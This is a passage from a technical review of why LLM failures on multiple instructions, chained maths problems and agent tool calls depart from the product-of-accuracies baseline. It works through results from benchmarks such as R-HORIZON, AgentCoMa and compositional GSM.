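Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, based on the phi coefficients of 601 pairs of constraints. Each coefficient is the median across models, calculated with the number of constraints held fixed. The coefficients have a mean of 0.067, and 54% of them are within 0.05 of zero.

Successes on different constraints don't appear close to independent. With eight constraints, average accuracy on each is 40.7%, so independence would give a joint accuracy of 0.08%. The models met all eight constraints in 5.7% of cases, about 75 times as often. The table shows how much of the difference weak correlation and variation between models can explain.

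| Assumption for eight constraints | Joint accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Every model has 40.7% accuracy; errors are independent | 0.08% |
| Every model has 40.7% accuracy; beta-binomial with a correlation of 0.067 | 0.5% |
| Each model has its own average accuracy; errors are independent | 1.5% |
| Each model has its own average accuracy; beta-binomial with a correlation of 0.067 | 2.7% |
| Measured | 5.7% |

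A correlation of 0.067 is small for one pair, but eight constraints form 28 pairs, and the effect on joint accuracy is sixfold. Differences between models matter more. GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 80.2% with eight constraints, which gives 17% when raised to the eighth power, and that one model accounts for about three quarters of the 1.5%. This part of the gap comes from pooling strong and weak models, so it is not evidence of dependence within a model.

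Differences between constraints don't explain the remaining gap on their own. Suppose a model always meets 15 of the 36 constraints and never meets the other 21. Its average accuracy is 41.7%, so the product rule gives a joint accuracy of 0.09% for eight constraints. But the chance that eight constraints drawn at random all come from the 15 easy ones is 0.02%, so randomly mixing easy and hard constraints lowers joint accuracy below what the product rule gives.

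However, the draws were not fully random, because the benchmark rejects incompatible combinations, which make up about 82% of possible sets of eight. One rule prevents a particular output format from appearing with any of twelve other constraints, most of which concern ordinary sentences. If such rules tend to group easy constraints together, they raise pooled joint accuracy, just as pairing questions of similar difficulty does. The published averages are not detailed enough to measure this effect.

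Results for individual models suggest that the typical phi also understates the dependence in some of them. Vasileva reports the smallest number of constraints at which each model's joint accuracy falls below 50%, so with one fewer constraint it was at least 50%.

| Model | Constraints | Average accuracy | Product | Joint accuracy | Correlation needed for 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
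| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 85.8% | 40% | at least 50% | 0.12 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 5 | 80.2% | 33% | at least 50% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 71.7% | 37% | at least 50% | 0.34 |

The last column assumes a beta-binomial distribution. All three values are well above 0.067, though this could be partly due to the grouping of compatible constraints. A median across 15 models can be close to zero even if a few models have strongly correlated failures. Strong models also contribute most of the complete successes.

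The models answered each prompt only once, with settings meant to remove randomness, so these correlations describe differences between prompts, not between repeated runs.

### The gap of 26 points with one constraint

Vasileva also compares joint accuracy with a prediction that assumes independence, and finds that joint accuracy exceeds the prediction by 26.4 percentage points with one constraint and 1.0 point with twelve. The gap with one constraint should be zero, because joint accuracy is then just the accuracy on that constraint.

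The cause seems to be the choice of baseline. The prediction multiplies each constraint's average accuracy over prompts of all sizes. With one constraint, joint accuracy was 70.7%, so the 26.4-point gap implies a prediction of 44.3%, close to the overall average of 42.8%. The gap is therefore mostly a load effect, since it is the difference between accuracy on a constraint alone and accuracy on the same constraint in prompts that usually contain several.

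The same baseline is too high for long prompts. Average accuracy with twelve constraints was 29%, well below the overall average used in the prediction. The baseline therefore exaggerates positive dependence in short prompts and hides it in long ones. Vasileva interprets the shrinking gap as convergence towards independence, but the gap would shrink even if the dependence stayed the same. She does recognise that the surplus comes from base rates, not from models trying harder on short lists.

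### Shared features of the output

The strongest correlations are between constraints that depend on the same feature of a response. Phi is 0.50 between writing a set number of sentences and making their first letters spell a word, because a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both. It is 0.49 between two constraints on the numbers in a text, and 0.52 between two constraints on document format. Vasileva grouped the constraints by the feature each one tests, such as sentences or numbers. The average size of phi was 0.113 for pairs within a group and 0.058 for pairs from different groups.

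She argues that nobody can improve joint accuracy by choosing constraints that go well together, because such pairs would have a negative phi and almost none do. But she has the sign backwards, since at fixed accuracies a positive phi makes success on both constraints more likely. Accuracy over all prompts is 54% for the number of sentences and 50% for the first letters, so if the two were independent, both would succeed 27% of the time. A phi of 0.50 raises this to about 39%. Other things being equal, someone who needs several constraints met at once would do better with constraints that depend on the same feature.

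Several other shared causes affect whole responses:

- **Refusals.** GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro declined to attempt about half of the possible prompts that they failed. A refusal usually fails most of the constraints.
- **Missing answer tags.** Models had to mark their final answer with tags. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of responses. In the others, the program checked the entire response, including any reasoning, which could violate several constraints at once.
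- **Grading errors.** In an earlier version with 30 constraints, about 10% of recorded failures were questionable. Some programs counted full stops inside computer code as the ends of sentences, so a single code block could cause several sentence-based checks to fail. Vasileva fixed most of the known problems before the final analysis.

Some failures also came from notes the models added to their answers. A model might write an essay without the letter "j" and then add a note saying it had avoided "j", which broke the rule.

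DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same overall score, 22.4%, for individual constraints and for complete success. Vasileva attributes this to missing tags, which make constraints fail together. But as in *IFHierBench*, the score for individual constraints gives more weight to long prompts, where the model does much worse, and this weighting alone would narrow the gap between the two scores.

### Planning, checking and trying again

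Vasileva tested three ways to improve results, each on three models. Asking a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and revise its response raised overall joint accuracy by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but made no difference for Claude 4.7 Opus. Taking the best of five attempts added at most 22 to 24 points, less than half the gain that independent attempts would have produced, because models tended to fail the same prompts again.

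Giving DeepSeek V4 Pro more room for its output, a change made for the planning test, had a larger effect than planning did. Even without a plan, the number of constraints at which its joint accuracy fell below 50% rose from three to five. Vasileva concludes that the main way to improve joint accuracy is to make the model more reliable on each constraint. The DeepSeek result fits that conclusion, but it also shows that one change to the conditions can improve accuracy on many constraints at once.

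### Five instructions on a coding problem

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on two sets of problems, one of practical programming tasks and one of contest problems, with up to five instructions about style, structure and documentation. The researchers write that each added instruction reduces the chance of complete success multiplicatively, but they don't test whether the product rule gives the right numbers. The published results make that test possible. The table uses prompts that give all five instructions at once, and the product is the average accuracy per instruction in those prompts, raised to the fifth power.

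| Model | Practical tasks: product | Practical tasks: joint accuracy | Contest problems: product | Contest problems: joint accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Opus | 46.0% | 46.8% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 35.5% | 35.3% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 39.0% | 41.0% |
| o4-mini | 41.9% | 41.3% | 21.9% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 30.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |
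| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.2% | 25.7% | 14.7% | 17.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.0% | 30.2% | 11.4% | 11.9% |

On the practical tasks, joint accuracy is within about two percentage points of the product for all seven models, and most of these accuracies are far enough from zero for the agreement to be informative. On the contest problems, joint accuracy is higher than the product for every model, by 0.5 to 5.3 points. A likely shared cause of the errors is that some contest problems need long code with many branches, which makes limits on both length and structure harder to obey.

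The load effect also differs between the two sets. On the practical tasks, average accuracy fell from 88.8% with one instruction to 85.6% with five for Claude 4 Opus, and from 85.0% to 79.1% for Kimi K2. On the contest problems, accuracy hardly changed for most of the seven models. As a result, even the product of standalone accuracies was lower than the joint accuracy. For o4-mini, the product was 21.0% and the joint accuracy was 27.2%.

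Extra instructions can also harm the main task. With five instructions in one prompt, the share of practical tasks on which the code passed its tests fell by an average of 5.8% relative to the original prompt. When Zhong and colleagues instead introduced the instructions one at a time over a conversation, models followed more of them on average, but the code failed its tests more often. In *When Instructions Multiply*, however, the share of correct programs stayed fairly stable as style instructions were added.

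The order of the instructions had a small effect. With all five in one prompt, models generally did best on the first. GPT-4o followed the first instruction on 78.8% of the practical tasks and the third on 71.4%. Vasileva shuffled the order in her experiment and found that position had almost no effect.

### When one constraint helps or hinders another

Some instructions seem to conflict even though a good writer could satisfy both, such as "be comprehensive" and "use at most 200 words". *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find such pairs. The method generates several responses to a prompt and compares how well they satisfy constraint B overall with how well the responses that satisfy constraint A also satisfy B. A enhances B if the responses that satisfy A do better on B, and interferes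 with B if they do worse.

Zhao and colleagues treat these influences as having a direction, from A to B. For constraints that simply pass or fail, the measure has no direction. They calculate the relative drop in B's success, which is

1 − P(both right) / (P(A right) × P(B right))

This quantity is another measure of dependence, and it is negative when errors are positively correlated. It stays the same when A and B are swapped, so it can't show which constraint affects the other. It also can't show whether something else affects both. The direction of an effect can appear only when constraints have graded scores.

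The estimates are also noisy because they rest on 11 responses per prompt. If a model meets each of two unrelated constraints half the time, the measure has a standard error of about 0.30, which equals the threshold above which Zhao and colleagues classify a pair as interfering. Their figures of 27.3% for conflicting constraints and 31.8% for isolated ones are therefore uncertain.

Their remedy is to add an instruction that reconciles the pair. If a text must be comprehensive but at most 200 words long, the added instruction might be to use short sections with bullet points for the key details. On a standard set of prompts, the full method raised the share of constraints that GPT-4o satisfied from 78.9% to 88.7%, compared with 84.5% for the method without the added instructions. So an extra instruction can have a positive load effect on the others. We can't tell from this improvement how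 dependence changed, because the task-level score gives partial credit and is not a joint accuracy.

One constraint can also interfere with another without making their failures correlated. If adding A to the prompt makes a model fail B every time, B's failures can't vary with A's. If A instead lowers B's accuracy from 90% to 50%, regardless of whether the model satisfies A, phi is zero. The weak correlations in Vasileva's experiment therefore don't rule out interference between pairs of constraints. A direct test would compare accuracy on B between otherwise similar prompts with and without A. StyleMBPP has only six style instructions, so it can't support that comparison at its largest prompt size, but Vasileva's varied combinations could.

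All three benchmarks that count instructions also exclude contradictions, which removes the clearest source of negative dependence. Vasileva tested contradictions separately, for example by banning a letter and requiring words that contain it. Joint accuracy on these prompts is zero by design. Models included the required words in at least 73% of cases and obeyed the ban in at most 7%.

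## Experiments in which the second question needs the first answer

In the experiments so far, a model could answer each question or follow each instruction without the others. In many tasks, though, one step produces a number or a name that the next step needs. Errors on linked steps can't be independent, but researchers still predict how often a model gets every step right by multiplying its accuracies on the steps tested separately.

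### What the product means for linked questions

Suppose question 2 contains an unknown number X, which is the answer to question 1. The chain rule gives

P(both right) = P(1 right) × P(2 right | 1 right)

Researchers measure standalone accuracy on question 2 by writing the correct value of X into it. This accuracy approximates the second factor in the product, which is accuracy on question 2 when the first answer is right, because a model that has just found the right X faces the same calculation. The product prediction can therefore be correct even though a wrong X almost always leads to a wrong second answer. For the unrelated pairs that Zhang and colleagues used, substituting standalone accuracy for the second factor requires errors on the two questions to be independent.

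Suppose a model has a standalone accuracy of 0.80 on question 1 and 0.70 on question 2. If neither factor changes in the composite prompt, joint accuracy is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. Accuracy in combination on question 2 is also 0.56, since the model gets it right only when it has the right X. The product of the accuracies in combination is 0.80 × 0.56 = 0.448, but dependence, with a phi of about 0.56, raises joint accuracy to 0.56 and exactly cancels the load effect. For linked questions, comparing each factor in the chain rule with the matching standalone accuracy is therefore more useful.

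The approximation is too high if the extra text, or the need to carry X over, makes question 2 harder. It can also be too low, because a cause that affects both questions raises P(2 right | 1 right) above standalone accuracy.

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) applies the product rule to ten linked questions about the quality of a clinical trial. It takes the share of individual questions on which a model respected the links and raises it to the tenth power. This predicts that Llama 3.3 70B would respect the links on all ten questions in 2.2% of trials, Qwen3 32B in 11.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89.4%. The observed figures were lower, at 0%, 8.8% and 89.0%. The paper attributes the differences partly to correlated errors, but positively correlated errors would have pushed the observed figures above the predictions. Differences in difficulty between the ten questions are a better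 explanation, because when accuracies vary, their average raised to the tenth power is higher than their product.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 models questions that combine two facts. The models often failed the combined question even when they could answer both parts, which the researchers called the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test with newer models and 18 tasks, such as finding a book's author and then the author's year of birth. They counted how often a model got the combination wrong when it got both steps right separately.

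This baseline differs from the product of two average accuracies. The comparison excludes any case in which either step is too hard for the model, so it doesn't matter whether hard first steps tend to come with hard second steps.

The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion parameters. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. Much of that difference is probably because o4-mini could use up to 2,000 reasoning tokens, while most of the models had to answer immediately. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed up to 18% of two-step questions whose parts they had answered correctly.

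Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for the intermediate answer inside the smaller Llama 3 3B. When the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite usually appeared in its internal states first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name. If the model goes straight from the film to the year, there is no first-step accuracy to multiply.

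### Chained school maths problems

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, applied the product rule directly. They built a test called compositional GSM from 1,200 pairs of school maths problems in GSM8K, replacing one number in the second problem with the answer to the first. In one pair, the number of female unicorns in the Scottish Highlands becomes the size of a locker. With S1 as standalone accuracy on the first problems and S2 as standalone accuracy on the altered second problems, they defined the reasoning gap as

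gap = accuracy on the pairs − S1 × S2

Most models fell below the prediction. In four families of models, the cheaper model's gap was 2 to 12 times as large as the more expensive one's, although the two scored similarly on ordinary GSM8K. GPT-4o mini almost matched GPT-4o on single problems but did much worse on pairs. Models specialised in mathematics also fell short. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solves over 80% of problems on a much harder competition benchmark, solved fewer than 60% of the pairs.

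One possible cause of the gap was leakage, where models had seen the original test questions during training. A model that had memorised the answers should do worse once a number changes. Most models scored about the same on the original and altered problems, so memorised answers can't explain much of the gap. Models could still be overfitting to the style of GSM8K, and another experiment suggests that this happens. When Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions, accuracy on pairs rose for 100 training steps but had fallen by step 400, while accuracy on single problems kept rising.

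Both factors in the chain rule fell for some models. Several solved the first problem less often when the second was also in the prompt, even though the first doesn't depend on the second. They tended to miss details such as "each" or "per month". Models also solved the second problem less often than when it was given alone, even in runs where they had got the first one right. Putting an unrelated problem first lowered accuracy on the second only slightly, so most of the loss on the second problem came from needing the first answer rather than from the extra text.

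### Longer chains

*R-HORIZON* (2025) extends the method to chains of up to 16 problems and tests 25 reasoning models. It keeps only problems with whole-number answers, uses a model to find a number in each that is essential to solving it, and replaces that number with a formula based on the previous answer. For example, if the previous answer is 809 and the next problem needs a 4, the prompt defines the missing number as the previous answer minus 805. A correct previous answer therefore restores the original problem exactly, so that problem's pass rate when posed alone is a suitable baseline.

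The theoretical accuracy of a chain is the product of these pass rates, p1 × p2 × … × pn, and a model gets credit only if every answer is right. The table compares measured accuracy with an approximation of this product, the average accuracy on single problems raised to the power n. The approximation is about right if the designers combined the problems at random.

| Model and problem set | One problem | Problems in chain | Rough prediction | Measured |
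| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking nearly matched the prediction on one year's exam and missed it by 38 points on the next, though its standalone accuracy was almost the same on both. A general inability to handle chains would not produce this difference. Each exam had only 28 usable problems for 30 chains, so each problem appears in about 18% of the five-problem chains. If the model always failed just three of the problems when they were linked, the predicted accuracy would fall from 67% to about 36%. Such failures could come from a real weakness on those problems or from a flaw in how the chains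 present them.

A control experiment with DeepSeek-R1-7B compared linked chains with the same kind of problems placed side by side without links. Accuracy fell below the theoretical value in both cases, and was significantly lower for the linked chains. Errors carried forward can't explain this extra loss, because a chain with one wrong answer has already failed. The links must have made the model less likely to solve the next problem even when all its earlier answers were right. Direct mistakes in calculating the linked number were fairly rare, so the altered wording may have made the problems harder. Models also often stopped after answering only some of the problems, as they did in *REST*.

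Models often got the last problem right even after getting an earlier one wrong. The *R-HORIZON* paper suggests that the problems were in the models' training data and that the models could recall the original numbers. In some cases they could also have guessed the missing number. One problem involves a 13th root of unity not equal to the missing number, and a mathematician would guess at once that the number is 1.

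Training on chains closed much of the gap. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and the reward usually depended only on the last answer in the chain. The predictions below are again powers of the average single-problem accuracy, measured after each kind of training.

| Training | Eight MATH500 problems: prediction | Eight MATH500 problems: measured | Two AIME 2024 problems: prediction | Two AIME 2024 problems: measured |
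| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59% | 11.8% | 23% | 16.4% |
| Single problems | 70% | 8.4% | 34% | 16.7% |
| Chains of two | 69% | 21.4% | 43% | 34.1% |
| Chains of two, reward only if both are right | 66% | 26.8% | 42% | 38.8% |
| Chains of four | 64% | 50.6% | 40% | 34.8% |

Training on single problems raised the predicted accuracy on chains but hardly changed the actual accuracy, so the shortfall grew. After training on chains of four problems, the model solved chains of eight about half the time, though it had never been trained on chains that long. Much of the original shortfall therefore reflected how the model had been trained, not a fixed limit on how much it can do in one response.

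### Mixing common sense and arithmetic

Each of the 180 test questions in *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines two easy steps, a commonsense choice followed by one arithmetic operation. For example, one question lists how many of each tool are in a garage and asks how many items go into a cabinet for electrical equipment. The commonsense part asks which tools are electrical, and the arithmetic part names those tools and asks for the total.

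Sixteen representative models got both parts right on 80% of questions when the parts were asked separately, but got 51% of the combined questions right. Models trained to reason did no better than the others. People without special expertise got both parts right on 79% of questions and got 83% of the combined questions right. Different people answered the parts and the combined questions, so the two human figures aren't precisely comparable.

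The choice of baseline doesn't explain this gap, because for each of the 16 models, the product of the two standalone accuracies is within two percentage points of the share of questions on which the model got both parts right. The choice matters more on Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions. Average accuracy was 69% on each step, which gives a product of 48%, but models got both steps right on 53% of questions and answered 52% of the combined questions correctly. Composition seems to help when the baseline is the product, but shows almost no effect when the baseline is the share of questions with both steps right. The gap was also below one point on MultiArith, where both steps are simple arithmetic.

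To test whether longer prompts caused the drop, Alazraki and colleagues inserted the numbers from the arithmetic step into the commonsense question, where they are irrelevant. Accuracy fell for most models, but much less than on the combined questions, so length and irrelevant numbers explain only part of the gap.

A more likely cause is that splitting the question removes some of its difficulty. One combined question gives the dimensions of a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom and asks how many square metres of floor you mop. The solver has to notice that you don't mop carpet. A separate question about which floors to mop reveals that there is a choice to make. If a model noticed the hidden choice in about 64% of the questions it could otherwise solve, this alone would reduce 80% to 51%. Noticing the choice is then a third subquestion, whose accuracy the experiment did not measure.

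Alazraki and colleagues found some evidence consistent with this in the models' neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of the neurons most relevant to the combined questions overlapped with those for the arithmetic step, and only 3% with those for the commonsense step. They examined only two models this way, and a correlation with neurons can't establish what caused the errors.

### Failing with every intermediate answer supplied

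Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tried to isolate failures of composition in harder mathematics. GPT-5.4 Thinking divided each of 354 problems into intermediate questions called milestones, and a problem with its milestones is called a problem family. Six models tried each milestone eight times. They also tried each whole problem eight times in each of three conditions, with no help, with a list of the milestones, and with both the milestones and their answers.

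The researchers count a family as a composition gap if the model solves every milestone at least once but never solves the whole problem, whatever help it gets. Composition gaps made up 33% to 48% of families, depending on the model. These figures apply to a deliberately difficult set, because the researchers had kept only problems that a small Qwen model failed in all eight attempts despite solving every milestone at least once.

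Solving each milestone at least once in eight attempts is a weak standard, because the successes can come from different attempts, as in the pass@K comparison by Liu and colleagues. If errors are independent, a model with 20% accuracy on each of two milestones meets this standard 69% of the time but gets both right in only 4% of attempts. Giving the model the milestone answers avoids this problem, since it no longer has to find them.

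A model given the milestone answers still has to take the final step. The milestone test leaves this step out because its answer is the answer to the whole problem, so there is no standalone accuracy for it. A model that can complete the step in 5% of attempts will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, even with the milestone answers supplied. That failure would count as a composition gap even if the final step were simply hard.

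The label also depends on how finely the milestones divide the problem. For 39 families, a second model wrote new lists with about three times as many milestones. Under the original lists, gpt-oss-20b had a composition gap on 12 of these families. None of the 12 kept that label under the new lists, usually because gpt-oss-20b failed at least one milestone.

### How strict grading can imitate failed composition

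If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong every time, however much help it gets. If the official answers to the milestones are correct, the result looks exactly like failed composition. Such errors are more common among problems selected because a model fails them. Suppose 3% of official answers are wrong, and a model fails all eight attempts on 20% of the problems whose official answers are correct. Then about 13% of the problems it fails on all eight attempts have a wrong official answer.

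Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review the composition gaps, and it attributed 22% to 29% of each model's cases to grading or format errors. With those cases removed, gaps remain in 24% to 37% of all families. This correction may be too small, because GPT-5.5 flagged only 6 of 20 families whose gaps the researchers had attributed to grading, and its judgements agreed with theirs only slightly more than expected by chance.

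The researchers also examined 100 problems that one model never solved. They judged that half had incomplete lists of milestones, 26 had faulty official answers, and only 18 were genuine failures of composition. The same model solved 11 of those 18 at least once when they ran it again, so many of these failures were partly due to bad luck in the original eight attempts.

They then gave the 18 problems to two other models with every milestone answer supplied, and graded the responses by hand. Qwen3-8B solved 16 at least once and was right in 106 of 144 attempts. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, solved all 18. Five of the problems had defective official answers, and one of those five also had wrong milestone answers. On another problem, Qwen3-8B put the correct maximum in one box and the points where it occurs in a second box. The grading program read only the last box, so it marked all eight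 correct responses wrong.

One problem gave an example of failed composition. Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but it got the area wrong every time, even though it was given both correct answers. gpt-oss-20b got the area right in six of eight attempts. These reruns can't establish how common such failures are, because the original model was no longer available and Qwen3-8B may be better at these problems than the original.

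A small test with code supports the same conclusion. On ten programming problems, the researchers graded answers by running them, and accepted a set of helper functions only if a complete program built from them passed the tests. When given the helper functions, Qwen3-8B solved all ten problems at least once, so there were no composition gaps.

Answer format can distort a comparison even when the answer key is correct. In *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026), a prompt to reason step by step raised Kimi-Audio's accuracy on spoken maths questions by 6.1 points, but the share of answers in the required format fell by 15.2 points. If the grader had accepted only that format, accuracy could have appeared to fall.

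### A theory of interference in code

In *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical reason why a model might do worse on two tasks in one prompt than the product rule predicts. They assume that while the model works on one task, the other adds random noise to the scores used to choose each token, and that this noise is as likely to help the correct token as to hurt it.

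Even such balanced noise lowers accuracy when a model is usually right. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.90. Noise of a given size might raise this to 0.985 or lower it to 0.55, for an average of 0.77. There is little room for improvement and plenty for harm, and a long program needs many correct tokens. For sufficiently long solutions, and with high probability over the noise, Wolf and colleagues prove that

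P(both right) ≤ P(1 right alone) × P(2 right alone) × e^(−Δ(L1 + L2)/4)

L1 and L2 are the lengths in tokens of the shortest correct solutions, and Δ is a positive constant that depends on the noise. The shortfall relative to the product thus grows exponentially with the length of the code.

One test of the theory used pairs of programming problems that don't need each other's answers. Llama 3 8B needed about twice as many attempts as the product rule predicts for most pairs of simple problems, and at least five times as many for most pairs of contest problems. Some contest pairs took 20 times as many. Llama 3 70B did much better on pairs of contest problems, but with four at once it usually needed more than five to ten times the predicted number.

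These results support the claim that sharing a prompt does harm, and more so for longer code, but not the size of the exponential effect. In a separate measurement on reference solutions, the probability of a correct program fell by a factor of e for every 20 tokens. For a 200-token program, that would mean a shortfall by a factor of about 22,000, far more than the observed factor of 5 to 20. The theory also assumes that the first solution never helps with the second and that noise always averages to zero. It does not account for the shorter reasoning seen in later experiments when questions share a prompt.

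### Separating a harder question from a carried-over error

A low joint score doesn't show which part of a linked task went wrong. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.90 on each of two questions asked separately, but a joint accuracy of 0.63 instead of the 0.81 the product rule predicts. Its accuracy on the first question may have dropped to 0.70, with each error carried over to the second. Or its accuracy on the first may still be 0.90, but its accuracy on the second after a correct first answer may have dropped to 0.70. In either case, the cause could be the link between the questions or just the longer prompt.

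Four versions of the second question would separate these explanations. Each row adds one difficulty to the row above it.

| Version of question 2 | Added difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Alone, with the right number written in | None |
| The same, after an unrelated question 1 | A longer prompt and a second task |
| The number replaced by X, with the right answer to question 1 supplied | Finding and using the value |
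| The number replaced by X, with question 1 left to the model | Solving question 1 first |

In the last version, the researcher has to grade both answers and compare accuracy on question 2 only in runs where the first answer was right. Otherwise, carried-over errors would make the second question look harder than it is. Hosseini and colleagues ran every version except the third, so their results are the most informative about the cause. *AgentCoMa* tested the effect of extra text on the first step only, and *R-HORIZON* compared linked and unlinked chains without a version that supplied the earlier answers. Wang and colleagues supplied the answers but did not measure the final step on its own for comparison.

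## Step-by-step records of agents and chains of tool calls

An agent works through a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment system, and reading each result before it makes the next call. Suppose a customer wants a refund on her last order, and the agent makes five calls:

1. Look up the customer's ID from her email address.
2. List the orders under that ID.
3. Fetch the price of the latest order.
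4. Refund that amount.
5. Email a confirmation.

Suppose an agent makes five tool calls, and every call after the first uses a value from an earlier one. If each call is right 95% of the time when all the calls before it are right, the agent gets all five right in 0.95^5, or about 77%, of runs.

But an agent can make errors and still succeed. If half of its wrong calls produce an error message and it then makes the right call, only 2.5% of calls stay wrong, and all five steps end correctly in 88% of runs. Some errors also don't affect the outcome. If a badly worded email doesn't count as a failure, only the other four calls have to be right, and the agent succeeds 81% of the time even if it corrects no errors.

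The p^N baseline also ignores the effect of one error on later calls. An agent that looks up the wrong ID will list the wrong customer's orders and refund the wrong amount, even if it makes those later calls correctly.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues use a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 64% survive. The chance of 100 steps without any error is 0.97^100 = 4.8% in both cases. The rates are invented, but the example shows that p^N can give the exact probability of a flawless run and still greatly underestimate the probability of success.

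### Planting errors in the history

When errors cluster in an agent's records, a hard task may have caused all of them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) deliberately inserted errors to test whether they cause further errors.

The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own, so any error was a failure to execute the plan. The researchers graded each turn by whether the new total followed from the model's previous total, so one mistake did not make every later turn wrong.

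Almost every model was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, still had every total right. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% per turn or lower to produce this result, so the model's accuracy must have fallen after the first turn.

To find out why accuracy falls, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, an effect of length, while much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. They call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations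 of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

Because the researchers chose the errors, differences in task difficulty can't explain this result. It is much stronger evidence than any correlation in ordinary records that errors cause further errors.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. Keeping only their earlier answers in the history, without the reasoning behind them, may also have helped.

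For models without such reasoning, keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt reduced self-conditioning. This works for a running total, which contains everything the next turn needs, but many tasks depend on older information. Telling models to recheck their totals worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.

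Reasoning also let models do many more additions in one response. Even large models managed no more than six at 80% accuracy without reasoning, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 with it and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate would be about one per 10,000 additions.

Self-conditioning cannot reduce the chance of a flawless run, because the first error in any run comes after a history with no errors. This means it can't explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake so early. After the first mistake, self-conditioning makes recovery less likely and lowers average accuracy over the rest of the run. Raising that lower average to the power N therefore underestimates the chance of a flawless run, as in the earlier example of an agent whose mistakes make its next step harder.

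### Do errors cluster in real tool use?

Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks by hand. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are much less certain than the experiment, because nobody planted the errors and deciding whether a step was correct often takes judgement.

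The way researchers grade tool calls can also make an error look more damaging than it is. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to eight calls in which each returned number determined which tool to use next. They measured accuracy on each call after a correct history and after the model's own. In chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B was right 57% of the time after a correct history and 18% after its own.

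Most of that gap comes from the grading. The tools calculated their results with hidden formulas, so after one wrong call the model had no way to work out the values on the correct path, and trying to correct itself could not raise its score. Across all the models, all 869 calls that followed an error counted as wrong.

Noorain and colleagues then regraded each call by whether it followed correctly from the value the model actually held. By this measure, an earlier error reduced accuracy by 15% in Llama 3.1 8B and 32% in ALLaM 2 7B, relative to accuracy after a correct history. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and both models are small. The much stronger Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298 calls, so its records contain no evidence about the effect of an error.

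*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of 108 tasks in software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops, reports that most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors. Hard tasks could cause both the errors and the failures, and this is harder to rule out in more realistic tasks like these.

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) addressed this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task from that benchmark. Lee counted a call as on-path if it used a tool that most successful runs of the task had used, and as off-path otherwise. Within a run, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path if the previous call was off-path than if it was on-path.

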